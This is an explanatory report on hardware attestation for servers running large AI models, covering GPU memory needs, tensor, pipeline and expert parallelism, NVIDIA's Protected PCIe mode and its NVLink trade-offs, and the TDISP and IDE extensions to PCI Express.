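# Attesting the Multi-GPU and Multi-Server Clusters That Serve Large AI Models

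## Why large models need many GPUs, and what attestation proves about one machine

Attestation is a procedure in which hardware signs a statement about its own state and someone elsewhere checks it. It belongs to confidential computing, the practice of running programs in a part of a computer that the computer's owner can neither read nor alter. It is meant for people with something to lose on machines they do not control, such as a hospital that sends patient records to a model in a cloud company's data centre, or an AI developer that puts its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) on another firm's servers. Neither can inspect the hardware in person, and an insider at the cloud company could lie about it, but a signature from the chip is much harder to fake.

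CPU makers offered such signatures first, and NVIDIA, whose graphics processors (GPUs) run many of the largest AI models, added them with its Hopper generation in 2023. But each chip's signature covers only that chip, and a large model runs on many chips at once.

### How much memory a trillion parameters take

A model's weights take up memory in proportion to their number and precision. A trillion parameters take 1 TB at 8 bits each and 2 TB at 16 bits. No single GPU has nearly that much memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, used a server with eight Hopper-generation H100 GPUs. Each has 80 GB, so the server has 640 GB. A server with eight B200s, from NVIDIA's later Blackwell generation, has a nominal 1,536 GB, according to the GPU cloud company Spheron (2026). If 183 GB of each GPU is usable,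 that server has about 1,464 GB of usable memory.

| Precision | Weights of a one-trillion-parameter model | H100s needed (80 GB) | B200s needed (183 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 7 | 3 |
| 8 bits | 1 TB | 13 | 6 |
| 16 bits | 2 TB | 25 | 11 |

Servers usually hold eight GPUs of this class, so the model needs two H100 servers or one B200 server at 8 bits, and four H100 servers or two B200 servers at 16 bits.

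Besides the weights, the server needs memory for the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in every active conversation to avoid recomputing them. An 8-bit model of this size leaves roughly 460 GB for the cache on eight B200s.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, is a convenient example because anyone can download its weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base*, the official model card, gives a total of 1 trillion parameters and an 8-bit storage format, so the download should come to about 1 TB. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, publish tested set-ups for Kimi K2. For conversations of up to 128,000 tokens, vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct* lists 16 H800s, a variant of the H100, as the smallest deployment of the 8-bit weights. Including the cache raises the table's 13 GPUs to 16. Lower precision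 reduces the memory needed. For a later model built on Kimi K2, vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* gives about 640 GB of total GPU memory at 4 bits, which is what one H100 server has. However, the set-up that vLLM lists as verified uses eight H200s, which have more memory.

The same model card lists only 32 billion "activated" parameters, but the other 968 billion must also stay in GPU memory because Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 384 alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing network picks 8 of them for each token. The next token may need a different 8, so all 384 must be ready.

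Open-weight models can now exceed a trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 4-bit weights, has 2.8 trillion, according to NVIDIA (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 1.4 TB, but Spheron puts the actual files at 1,561 GB, about 25 GB more than the nominal memory of eight B200 GPUs.

### Three ways to split a model, and what crosses between the GPUs

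Engineers have three main ways to spread a model over GPUs, and they often combine them. All three send activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes from the user's text, between GPUs while the model runs. The weights normally stay on the GPUs where the server loaded them at start-up. An eavesdropper on the links between GPUs would see data that depends on both the prompt and the weights.

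In tensor parallelism every GPU holds a slice of every layer. Take a layer that multiplies an input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and split it over eight GPUs. If the split runs by columns, GPU number $i$ computes $xW_i$, which is one eighth of the output vector, and needs nothing from the others. If the split runs by rows, each GPU holds one eighth of the input and computes a partial result of full length, and the true output is the sum

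$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{8} x_i W_i$$

Each GPU needs that total, so the eight GPUs exchange partial results and add them up in an operation called all-reduce. Designers usually pair the two splits, columns first and rows second, so that two or three matrices need only one all-reduce. AMD's guide to running Kimi K3 on eight AMD GPUs describes this layout tensor by tensor. Every GPU keeps a slice of every expert, so the 1,446 GB of expert weights come to 181 GB per GPU.

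Tensor parallelism requires the GPUs to exchange data constantly. Kimi K2 has 61 layers and represents each token internally as a vector of 7,168 numbers. Each layer needs two all-reduces, one after the attention step and one after the feed-forward or expert step, for a total of 122 per token. At 16 bits per number, each GPU contributes about 14 KB to each all-reduce, or about 1.7 MB per token. Any delay on the links recurs 122 times for each token, so engineers prefer to keep tensor parallelism inside one server, where the GPUs communicate over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast interconnect.

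Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. For example, one group of GPUs might hold the first half of the layers and pass its output to a second group that holds the rest. Only the activations at the cut have to travel between the groups, one vector per token, so the method suits slower links. Lambda, another GPU cloud company, deploys Kimi K3 as a two-stage pipeline across two servers, with tensor parallelism over the eight GPUs inside each server.

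Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. Each GPU holds several whole experts, and a token's activations travel to the GPUs that hold the experts the router picked, then back again. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running Kimi K2 on 128 H200 GPUs, where the two main difficulties were communication time between servers and uneven load, since some experts get far more tokens than others. The amount of traffic on each link depends on the routing, and so on the text. Encryption would hide the contents of this traffic from an eavesdropper but not its volume.

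A large model runs on many GPUs, so the wiring between them is part of the computer that serves it. The first attestation that NVIDIA and the CPU makers built was for a simpler machine, with one GPU and no such wiring.

### One confidential VM with one GPU, step by step

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's operator cannot read or alter. On servers it is usually a confidential VM, a virtual machine that runs inside a TEE. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP provide confidential VMs. The CPU encrypts the VM's memory with a key unique to that VM and blocks access by the hypervisor, the host program that starts and schedules virtual machines.

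When the operator launches the VM, the CPU computes a cryptographic hash of its initial contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the input changes, and a hash recorded for later checking is a measurement. Boot then proceeds in stages, and each stage hashes the next one, $c$, before handing over control. Intel TDX keeps these later hashes in registers that software can extend but not overwrite:

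$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(c))$$

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a tampered component cannot remove its own trace. It can add entries, but it cannot restore the value that the untampered system would have produced.

The GPU has its own boot process. A secret key is stored in fuses on the chip during manufacture, and the chip's hardware rejects any firmware without a valid NVIDIA signature. If the operator has switched the GPU to confidential-computing mode (CC mode), the GPU also restricts the host's access as it starts. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the whole 16 MB window through which the host normally sees an H100's control registers. Without CC mode, 7.94% of the fields returned values. With it, 99.78% returned zero and only 1,042 fields (0.02%) still held values. NVIDIA has not published what those remaining fields do, though the researchers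 have asked it to.

Next, the NVIDIA driver inside the VM opens a session with the GPU using SPDM, a standard protocol for proving a device's identity and agreeing on keys. The driver and GPU carry out a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties establish a shared secret over a line that others can read, and derive their working keys from that secret. Gu and colleagues counted 44 such keys on an H100, with separate ones for commands, error messages and each direction of each copy engine (a unit that moves data in and out of the GPU).

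They need these keys because the GPU cannot read the VM's private memory. Data passes through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary shared memory that the host can see. The driver encrypts data and places it there, a copy engine on the GPU fetches it and decrypts it into protected GPU memory, and results return the same way. The encryption method, AES-GCM, attaches a tag that exposes any change to the data. Both ends also keep a counter that goes into each message, so the check fails if an attacker resends an old one. Blackwell GPUs can work without the bounce buffer when the CPU and firmware support direct device assignment.

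The channel is now private, but the VM still has to establish that a sound GPU is at the other end. A verifier, the program or service that checks attestation evidence, supplies a fresh random number called a nonce. The GPU puts the nonce and its measurements into an attestation report and signs the report with an attestation key. The GPU derives this key from its fused secret and the measurements of the firmware that started, and certifies it with its permanent identity key. An old report would have the wrong nonce, so the operator cannot record a good report and replay it after changing the firmware.

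The verifier then checks the evidence in the order that Gu and colleagues reconstructed. It follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root, using its own copy of the root certificate so that a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one. It asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates, and checks the signature on the report. Finally, it fetches the reference values, which are the known-good measurements that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and of the GPU's boot firmware (the VBIOS), and compares them with the report record by record. The GPU fails if any record doesn't match.

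The CPU produces its own signed report, usually called a quote. It contains measurements of the VM and a field that software in the VM can fill with data of its choice. That software often uses the field for the nonce and the hash of a public key that the VM has just generated. Whoever built the VM image supplies the reference values for the quote, since only they can say what the image's hash should be.

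The quote also matters for the GPU. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that programs can run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds. But the software that marks the GPU as ready runs in the VM, so a modified VM could skip the check and mark the GPU ready anyway. An outside party could detect this only from the CPU's measurements. Intel therefore describes GPU-only attestation as an incomplete solution. Its verification service, Trust Authority, collects CPU and GPU evidence separately, checks the CPU evidence itself, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verification service, and issues one signed token with both sets of results.

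The last step is key release, which enforces the verdict. The owner of the weights stores them encrypted on the cloud company's disks and keeps the key. If the CPU and GPU both pass, the owner's key server encrypts the weights key to the public key whose hash is in the quote, so only the VM that produced the quote can decrypt it. The VM then decrypts the weights in its private memory and sends them to the GPU through the SPDM-protected channel. If the operator later resets or replaces the GPU, the session keys are lost and a replacement GPU can't read the traffic, so the verdict continues to apply after the report for as long as the session lasts.

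### What the GPU's report covers

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every claim that NVIDIA's verifier outputs about a GPU after checking its report. The current version has 31 entries per device, including the hardware model and a unique device identifier, the driver and VBIOS versions, the state of each certificate chain, whether the nonce matched, whether the measurements matched the reference values, and whether secure boot and the debugging facilities are on. The debugging check should be strict because NVIDIA GPUs have a development mode that leaves encryption running but opens the performance counters, which could leak information about the program. A verifier that ignored the debug state might accept a GPU in this mode.

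None of the claims concerns model weights. The underlying report has 64 measurement records, but those cover firmware and configuration, and it is hard to see how they could include weights. NVIDIA publishes the reference values with each driver and VBIOS release, and it cannot publish a known-good hash for a model that a customer has not yet trained. The GPU also produces the report before it may run programs, when its memory holds no weights. A GPU with a perfect report could therefore still run the wrong model, or a secretly altered copy of the right one. Evidence about the weights has to come from software in the VM, as in the scheme of *Attestable Audit* (2026), where a measured server program hashes the weights it loads and adds the result to the CPU's evidence.

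NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process and claims for attesting a single GPU as identical to Hopper's. The documentation is slightly out of date, since the description of the claim that checks the GPU's architecture still allows only Hopper and the older Ampere generation.

### Which attackers the design is meant to stop

All of this holds only against some attackers. Nertney and Mandakolathur's threat model covers software attacks, basic physical attacks, cryptographic attacks, replay of old data, and rollback to older software with known holes. Their example of a basic physical attack is an interposer, a device that someone inserts into a connection such as PCIe (the standard link between CPU and GPU) to record or change what passes. Sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service are out of scope, so an operator can still shut the machine down. Gu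 and colleagues describe the same boundary and give opening the chip package to probe its memory as an example of a sophisticated physical attack. NVIDIA leaves that memory unencrypted, reasoning that an interposer can't reach it because it sits in the same package as the processor.

NVIDIA drew the line between "basic" and "sophisticated" attacks, and a buyer who fears a well-funded government may want it drawn elsewhere. Gu and colleagues also found weaknesses in what NVIDIA does claim to cover. They examined six paths that data takes between the VM and the GPU. On the path for management commands, the contents were encrypted but most of the surrounding bookkeeping data was not. A hostile host could follow the status of the commands, and by changing the exposed pointers it could reorder, repeat or drop some of them, which the researchers think may partly undermine the integrity of execution.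 They could not assess the path for ordinary GPU programs because NVIDIA keeps that software closed. They reported their findings to NVIDIA, none of which would let an attacker read the weights off the bus. More seriously, they warn that whoever breaks into the confidential VM has effectively broken the GPU's protection too, and they cite a long run of published flaws in both AMD's and Intel's VM technologies.

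Their server had eight GPUs, but they tested only one because confidential computing on that machine did not yet support several at once. The test therefore doesn't cover the multi-GPU setup that a model like Kimi K2 needs. Verifiers already accept evidence from several GPUs in one request. Intel's service takes up to eight, and NVIDIA's returns one overall token with separate claims for each device. If one measured VM holds an SPDM session with each of eight GPUs and all eight reports pass, the owner of the weights can conclude that the VM is connected to eight genuine, correctly configured GPUs.

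GPUs exchange activations over NVLink many times for every token, but an ordinary GPU report contains little information about what else is connected to those links or whether anyone can listen in. IETF's *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026), a draft standard for joint CPU and GPU verdicts, assumes in its trust model that GPUs do not share confidential data over links such as NVLink, which rules out tensor parallelism on confidential data. NVIDIA's verifier for Hopper servers with eight GPUs does check the switches between the GPUs and the layout of their connections, according to NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*. A second server adds another CPU, with its own VM and quote, and a network between the servers. A verifier must therefore check more than valid single-chip reports before it can vouch for the links, the membership of the group and the piece of the model that each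 GPU holds.

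## Eight Hopper GPUs in one confidential VM: Protected PCIe mode

Protected PCIe (PPCIE) is NVIDIA's mode for attesting a whole server of linked Hopper GPUs. The operator assigns eight GPUs to one confidential VM, along with the four NVSwitch chips that route NVLink traffic between them. The mode encrypts PCIe traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but does not encrypt traffic between GPUs.

### What goes into the VM

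NVIDIA (2025) restricts Protected PCIe mode to air-cooled servers built on HGX, its eight-GPU board, and to a VM that receives all eight GPUs and all four switches. The GPUs can be H100s or H200s, so vLLM's eight-H200 set-up for Kimi K2.6 can meet these requirements.

Protected PCIe mode moves data between the CPU and each GPU through encrypted bounce buffers, as in the single-GPU case. Gu and colleagues counted 44 session keys on one H100, so if each of the eight GPUs derives that many, the VM holds 352.

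Protected PCIe mode gives up the encryption between GPUs in NVIDIA's general design for multi-GPU confidential computing, so activations travel over NVLink as plain data. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its PPCIE verifier, the general design places NVLink and the switches outside the trust boundary, so a copy engine on the sending GPU has to encrypt everything and one on the receiving GPU has to decrypt it. Gu and colleagues explain that a GPU can't read another GPU's protected memory, so the sender would encrypt the data into a small unprotected area, and the receiver would copy it from there and decrypt it into its protected memory. Each pair of GPUs would need its own keys, and eight GPUs make 28 pairs.

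Tensor parallelism would repeat that detour at every all-reduce. For pieces as small as Kimi K2's 14 KB, the fixed delay of starting a copy would probably take longer than the encryption. NVIDIA therefore created a mode that, according to NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier*, "alters the security model to trust data going across NVLink interconnects".

Hopper customers have no encrypted alternative for using several GPUs together. In ordinary CC mode, a VM can have only one GPU, and GPUs in different VMs can't exchange data directly. In August 2025, NVIDIA called the one-GPU limit temporary. Encrypted NVLink came with the Blackwell generation.

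### Why all eight GPUs go to one tenant

An operator can either put every GPU in CC mode and give each to a separate VM, or put every GPU in PPCIE mode and give them all to one VM. A Lenovo Press guide to setting up Lenovo servers lists the same two options. An operator can't split the server between two confidential customers with four GPUs each.

This is because each H100 connects to all four switches, as Gu and colleagues note of their own server. If two customers had four GPUs each, both sets of unencrypted activations would pass through the same switches, and whoever configured the switches would decide where the data went. In PPCIE mode, the VM that owns the GPUs also owns the switches. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* lists two requirements for running the verifier that reflect this: a single tenant must hold all twelve devices, and the required software must include Fabric Manager, the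 NVIDIA program that sets up routes through the switches.

The customer therefore doesn't have to trust other tenants or the host's software with the traffic between GPUs, but does have to trust the circuit board and everyone with physical access to it. A customer whose model needs only three GPUs must still take all eight.

### The verifier, step by step

NVIDIA's PPCIE verifier is a program that runs inside the VM and checks the whole group. Its *Architecture* page divides the process into sixteen steps, and NVIDIA has published the output of a successful run.

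The program first counts the devices, and in the sample run it finds eight GPUs and four switches. It then runs a pre-check to confirm that each device is configured for confidential computing. Because the pre-check runs before the program collects any signed evidence, it can catch an accidental misconfiguration but offers little protection against a dishonest host.

Next, the program generates a nonce and collects a signed report from each of the eight GPUs. The user can have software in the VM check the reports (local mode) or have the program send the evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service (remote mode). Either way, each report goes through the same checks as a single GPU's. The program then compares the results with a policy, a file of rules about which claims must hold.

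The program checks the switches only if the GPUs pass. It generates a second nonce, fetches a report from each of the four switches and checks the reports the same way. This is necessary because the switches handle activations unencrypted. A switch with altered firmware or the wrong settings could copy them elsewhere, and no GPU report would show it. Only LS10 switches qualify, and they need a driver that supports Protected PCIe mode.

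After the switches pass, the program runs a topology check, which tests whether the devices are connected as expected. It then marks the GPUs as ready and prints a table of results for the GPU pre-checks, switch pre-checks, GPU attestation, switch attestation and topology checks. All five read "SUCCESS" in the sample. The order of these last steps follows NVIDIA's description. The sample alone doesn't confirm it, because the topology check appears only in the table, which comes after the message that the GPUs are ready.

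Setting the ready state requires administrator rights in the VM. NVIDIA notes that users can also set it by hand and that GPUs in development mode start with it already set, so a working server does not prove that the check took place.

The nonces have a similar weakness. In the sample run, the program in the VM generated both, so it can check that the reports are fresh, but a remote customer can't. Version 2 of the verifier lets the user supply a nonce and previously collected evidence files, and the example in NVIDIA's guide uses one nonce for both the GPU file and the switch file. A customer could send the VM a random nonce and require all twelve reports to contain it.

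A complete check of the server involves thirteen signed items:

| Signed item | Number | What it covers | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU report | 8 | Firmware and configuration of one GPU | NVIDIA's verifier, in the VM or through NVIDIA's service |
| Switch report | 4 | Firmware and configuration of one NVSwitch | NVIDIA's verifier, in the VM or through NVIDIA's service |
| CPU quote | 1 | The software that started in the VM | A separate verifier for Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP |

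NVIDIA's program leaves out the CPU quote, although the quote is the only evidence that the VM ran an honest copy of the program. A separate procedure has to tie the other twelve items to the quote.

### What the topology check adds

Twelve valid reports, one from each of the eight GPUs and four switches, prove that the devices are genuine and in a good state, but not that the GPUs are wired to those switches.

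Suppose an operator has two servers, A and B. The customer's VM runs on A, whose switches have old firmware with a known vulnerability. Since the host controls how the VM reaches its devices, the operator might try to forward the VM's requests for switch evidence to the four up-to-date switches in B. All twelve reports would pass, but the four switches that actually carry the customer's activations would go unchecked. Checking the wiring can catch this because A's GPUs don't connect to B's switches.

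For the check to work against a determined host, the signed reports have to identify each device's neighbours. Each GPU's report would list the switches its links connect to, and each switch's report would list its GPUs. With eight GPUs and four switches, the verifier could confirm all 32 pairs from both ends. If the check relied instead on unsigned information that the driver reads over PCIe, a hostile host might be able to forge it. NVIDIA states the purpose of the check, but its description of the verifier doesn't list the fields the verifier compares. A customer who needs to know would have to read the source code, which NVIDIA has published.

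NVIDIA's remote service evaluates the GPU and switch reports, but the program in the VM checks the topology. A remote customer who receives the service's two verdicts still needs either a reason to trust that program or a way to repeat the topology check from the original reports. The check also would not detect a probe on a wire, because a probe doesn't change any device's identity or settings.

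Users have little control over the rules for passing. The page with the sample output describes the policy files as built in and "not configurable", so a bank could not use this program to require a particular driver version, and nobody could loosen the rules through its options. This restriction applies to version 1 of the verifier, whose command options the page uses and which NVIDIA has since deprecated. Version 2 accepts a policy file from the user, but NVIDIA doesn't say whether the user's rules replace the built-in ones or add to them, and none of the listed options changes the topology check.

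### Could someone read the links between the GPUs?

In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, Yifan-Tan asked whether a physical attack could compromise data on NVLink and NVSwitch. NVIDIA replied that it could, but described three practical obstacles. Because NVLink is proprietary, an attacker may struggle to get a protocol analyser, an instrument that records and decodes traffic on a link. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach the analyser. Attaching it might also disturb the signal enough to slow the system or corrupt data, which the user might notice. NVIDIA added that customers had asked for the mode, which it designed "with an explicit tradeoff between performance and security".

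The scarcity of NVLink analysers keeps out a curious technician, but it is the weakest of these obstacles against a well-funded attacker. In its reply, NVIDIA assumes only that they are harder to find than PCIe analysers. The companies that design and test NVLink hardware must have some way to observe it, and a government could buy, steal or build an analyser. An attacker could also record the raw signal and decode it later.

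Modifying the board is harder, but the mode's main adversary is the operator, who has the server in a locked building for years and can take it out of service without explaining why. The H100s in these servers are also modules that plug into the board, so an attacker might place a thin adapter between a module and its connector without changing the board's wiring. NVIDIA's threat model already counts such an interposer on PCIe as a basic physical attack, which its encryption is meant to defeat. An interposer on NVLink would be harder to build because NVLink runs much faster, but it would be the same kind of attack.

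The chance of detection is the hardest obstacle to assess. A clumsy probe would cause errors, but to detect it, a customer would need to know the server's normal error rate and be able to tell a probe from a failing connector or a software fault. NVIDIA reported slowdowns of up to 10% in this mode from one version of NCCL, its library for all-reduce and similar operations. A customer who saw a similar drop would reasonably blame the software, and by then the attacker would already have some of the data.

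The forum thread contains no example of a successful tap on NVLink and no test showing that one would fail, so the reply is only an estimate of how difficult a tap would be. It also covers only reading the traffic, and Gu and colleagues point out that someone on these links may be able to tamper with it too. Unlike the PCIe traffic, plain NVLink data has no authentication tag to expose changes. An attacker who could alter a partial sum on its way to another GPU could change the model's answer while all thirteen signed items remained valid.

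For a hospital worried about a careless or dishonest employee of its cloud provider, Protected PCIe mode is much safer than an ordinary server because software on the host can't read the links. The mode gives much less protection to an AI developer that wants to keep its weights from a state with access to the data centre. An attacker could collect activations from the links for as long as the server ran, and those activations depend on the weights.

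NVIDIA was less direct about this in its publicity than in its forum reply. When it announced the mode's general release, it wrote that its confidential computing spares companies a choice between performance and security, and it listed the removal of NVLink encryption, to improve performance, among the changes. It is hard to establish from public data how much faster this change made the system. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, looked for earlier measurements and found only one paper that analysed Hopper with several GPUs. Both work at Tinfoil, a company that serves models from confidential VMs.

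### What an independent study could and could not establish

Nobody outside NVIDIA can yet vouch for the whole design. The most thorough public analysis is the single-GPU study by Gu and colleagues, which discussed PPCIE but did not test it. Its results for the path between CPU and GPU should largely apply to PPCIE, which uses the same bounce buffers.

NVIDIA publishes the source of its kernel drivers, so the researchers added logging to record what the drivers exchanged with the GPU. CUDA, the software layer through which programs use the GPU, is closed source, so they substituted their own copy of the encryption library it calls. This showed them when CUDA encrypted something and with which keys.

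With these methods they found several leaks beyond the exposed command pointers. The host can find the command queues in shared memory fairly easily, because the table that lists their addresses begins with its own address. An attacker can scan memory one page at a time until a page starts with the number of its own location. The time a transfer takes also leaks information about its size. Over one VM's lifetime, the researchers timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU's control processor, and those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. Memory erasure is exposed too. The GPU checks a signature on each erase command, but the host can read both the commands and the signals that report completion. It could watch the erasing and might forge a completion signal. A host with eight GPUs would have eight sets of these leaks to observe, although the researchers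 didn't test whether combining them reveals more.

Because the firmware is closed, the researchers could not answer some more basic questions. They could not settle which of the GPU's internal processors produces the attestation report. An NVIDIA talk names one processor and the company's patents name another. The researchers lean towards the patents' version and argue that the answer does not affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted area. They also could not see how one processor hands over to the next during boot. They saw CUDA fetch encryption keys but not what it did with them, and they call their account of how weights and programs cross the bus "reasoned speculation". This last gap matters most to someone serving a large model, because the weights and prompts cross that bus.

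The study includes no experiments on the switches, so it provides no independent evidence about their firmware, their reports or the topology check. Customers have to rely on NVIDIA's claims about them.

### Where the mode stands

At general release, the mode required NVIDIA driver 570 or later, CUDA 12.8, firmware 1.7.0 and a recent AMD or Intel server processor. By the August 2025 release, which came with driver 580.65.06 and CUDA 13.0, the minimum firmware was 1.8.0. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that firmware 1.6.0 can make a GPU drop off the PCIe bus at boot, and that an operator who installs 1.8.0 can't go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. This restriction also prevents operators from reintroducing flaws that newer firmware has fixed.

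NVIDIA lists limits that affect a server meant to run for months. PPCIE doesn't support key rotation, the periodic replacement of the keys that protect PCIe traffic, so an attacker can record and analyse a growing amount of data encrypted under the same keys for as long as the VM runs. Each copy channel also has a finite supply of initialisation vectors, numbers that AES-GCM must never use twice with one key. When the supply runs out, transfers fail and the application crashes, which is safer than reusing a number. The remedy for both problems is to shut down the VM and start it again, which requires attesting all the devices again and reloading hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

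Setting up the mode can also be difficult. In *After launched the 8 gpu tdx vm, nvswitch raise error*, zjeff described switches that failed to start in an eight-GPU VM, even after several hard reboots and attempts on servers from different vendors. The respondent asked whether the GPUs were Hopper or Blackwell, because Fabric Manager runs on the host for one generation and in the VM for the other.

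The evidence for cloud support is thinner. NVIDIA lists Microsoft Azure's Hyper-V and the open-source KVM as supported hypervisors. Google Cloud's confidential-computing interface has a format for PPCIE evidence, with one list for GPU reports and another for switch reports. Neither fact shows that a customer can rent such a server today. Google's format also has no field for a topology result, so a service that receives the two lists has to work out the wiring itself or proceed without knowing it.

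Other companies' tools can collect the evidence, but NVIDIA still tends to judge it. Confident Security, which sells private AI services, announces a free library in *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing*. The library gathers reports from Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and from LS10 switches and sends them to NVIDIA's service for verification. Intel's service also leaves the GPU evidence to NVIDIA. With either one, a second company's code handles the evidence, but NVIDIA still makes the chips, publishes the reference values and decides whether the GPUs pass.

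## Assigning a GPU directly to a confidential VM: TDISP and PCIe link encryption

Protected PCIe mode still passes everything between the CPU and the GPUs through bounce buffers, because the CPU treats every device as untrusted. Two extensions to the PCI Express standard are meant to remove the need for these buffers. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a confidential VM check a device and then give it access to the VM's private memory. With Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), the hardware at each end of a PCIe link encrypts the traffic. PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCI Express, added TDISP as an option after almost two years of work (Solomon, 2023, *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*). Intel's implementation is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO.

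### Why the data has to be copied

Devices normally read and write the server's memory by direct memory access (DMA), without the CPU handling each byte. AMD (2023) explains in *AMD SEV-TIO* that its processors treat every such access as if it came from the host's software. A GPU can therefore reach only the memory that a confidential VM shares with the host. Intel TDX has the same restriction.

To load an 8-bit copy of Kimi K2, software in the VM has to encrypt about 1 TB and copy it into bounce buffers before the server can answer its first prompt. The text transferred afterwards is tiny by comparison, but the extra steps add a fixed delay to every transfer, however small, so the slowdown depends heavily on the workload.

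The detour through shared memory also exposes information. The VM has to operate the device's control registers that way too, so the host's software can watch that traffic, and each device maker has to work out for itself what to encrypt. Gu and colleagues found leaks on the H100 that show how easily such a design can miss something.

### From an unknown device to a trusted one

TDISP relies on two security managers, one on the host and one on the device. On an Intel server, the host's manager is the TDX module, software that runs in a protected mode of the CPU. AMD uses the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip. The hypervisor starts most of the steps and carries messages between the two managers, but encryption prevents it from reading or forging them. At the end, the VM receives a device interface, which can be a whole GPU or one of several virtual devices on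 a single card. NVIDIA's confidential modes assign whole GPUs.

The host's software first finds that a device supports TDISP and asks the host's security manager to connect to the device's security manager. The two managers open an SPDM session, in which they agree on versions and algorithms, the device presents its certificates, both sides derive keys, and the device sends signed measurements of its firmware and configuration. The TDX module hashes this evidence and keeps the hash, while the hypervisor keeps the evidence to give to VMs later.

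In ordinary CC mode, the NVIDIA driver inside the VM runs the SPDM session. *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, a December 2025 request to add the new mechanisms to Linux, explains that this job moves to the CPU maker's trusted component so that a confidential VM can later have that component attest to the device. The VM could not trust an attestation from a driver that the host controls.

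Once the session is open, the managers set up the keys for the PCIe link. Many servers have PCIe switches between the CPU and the GPUs, and IDE can handle them in two ways. Link IDE encrypts each hop separately, so every switch decrypts the traffic. Selective IDE encrypts it from the CPU's port to the device, and the switches forward data they can't read. Intel's *TDX Connect Architecture Specification* (2025) uses only selective IDE for confidential devices, so the customer doesn't have to trust the switches.

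The TDX module generates six random 256-bit keys per device, one for each direction of three classes of traffic (roughly writes, read requests and replies). It loads them into the CPU's port and sends them to the device through the SPDM session. It can replace them while the device is running, whereas replacing the keys in Protected PCIe mode requires restarting the VM.

At this point the VM still sees the GPU as an ordinary, untrusted device. When software in the VM discovers that the GPU supports TDISP, it asks the hypervisor to make the device private, and the hypervisor has the security manager send the device a lock request. From then on, the host can't change any setting that affects security without causing an error. Without the lock, a dishonest host could show the VM a safe configuration and then change it.

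The device then produces an interface report describing the configuration it has just locked. The most important part lists where the device's registers appear in memory. Programs operate a device by reading and writing those addresses, and the hypervisor decides what lies behind each address that the VM uses. According to AMD, the hypervisor could, for example, map the registers in the wrong order, leave gaps between them or map the addresses to a different device. The VM can catch this by comparing the report with the addresses it has received.

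Software in the VM now has the certificate chain, the measurements and the interface report. On an Intel server, these arrive through the hypervisor, so the software hashes them and asks the TDX module to compare the results with the hashes the module recorded. The hashes won't match if, for example, the host connects the VM to a GPU with outdated firmware but supplies evidence from another GPU with current firmware. On an AMD server, the VM retrieves the evidence from the Secure Processor over a protected channel.

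Intel (2022), in a guide for software developers, lists four questions that the VM must answer before it accepts the device:

1. Are the device's identity and measurements acceptable?
2. Is there a secure SPDM session, and does the identity that opened it match the one reported to the VM?
3. Did the TDX module install all the keys for the encrypted link?
4. Did the hypervisor configure the device and map it into the VM's memory as expected?

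The TDX module can settle the second and third questions. The fourth requires the interface report, and the first depends on a policy that someone has to write. A typical policy would require a certificate from a trusted manufacturer and measurements that match the manufacturer's latest reference values. The VM can apply the policy itself or leave the decision to an outside party. A proposed Linux patch, *Add Device Security (TVM Guest) operations support*, has a relying party authorise the device after checking its measurements and the state of the VM.

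The evidence may be out of date by then, because the host collected it when first connecting the device and the device's firmware may have changed since. Intel's specification therefore lets the VM request new measurements and supply a nonce, which the device signs along with them. A long-running VM could repeat this check as often as its owner likes.

If the answers are satisfactory, software in the VM accepts the device's registers and its access to private memory. The TDX module keeps the mappings for both inactive until then. The VM then asks for a start message, which moves the interface to its running state. The device marks its memory requests as coming from a trusted interface, and the CPU's port decrypts and authenticates each one. The IOMMU, which checks the memory addresses devices use, lets only marked requests reach private memory. The hypervisor can't loosen this rule because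 only the security manager can write the tables that enforce it.

| State of the interface | What the host can do | What the device can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Change any setting | Work as an ordinary device, using shared memory |
| Locked | Change nothing that affects security without causing an error | Report its configuration, but not move data |
| Run | Change nothing that affects security without causing an error | Read and write the private memory that the VM has opened to it |
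| Error | Unbind the device and start again | Nothing that involves the VM's private data |

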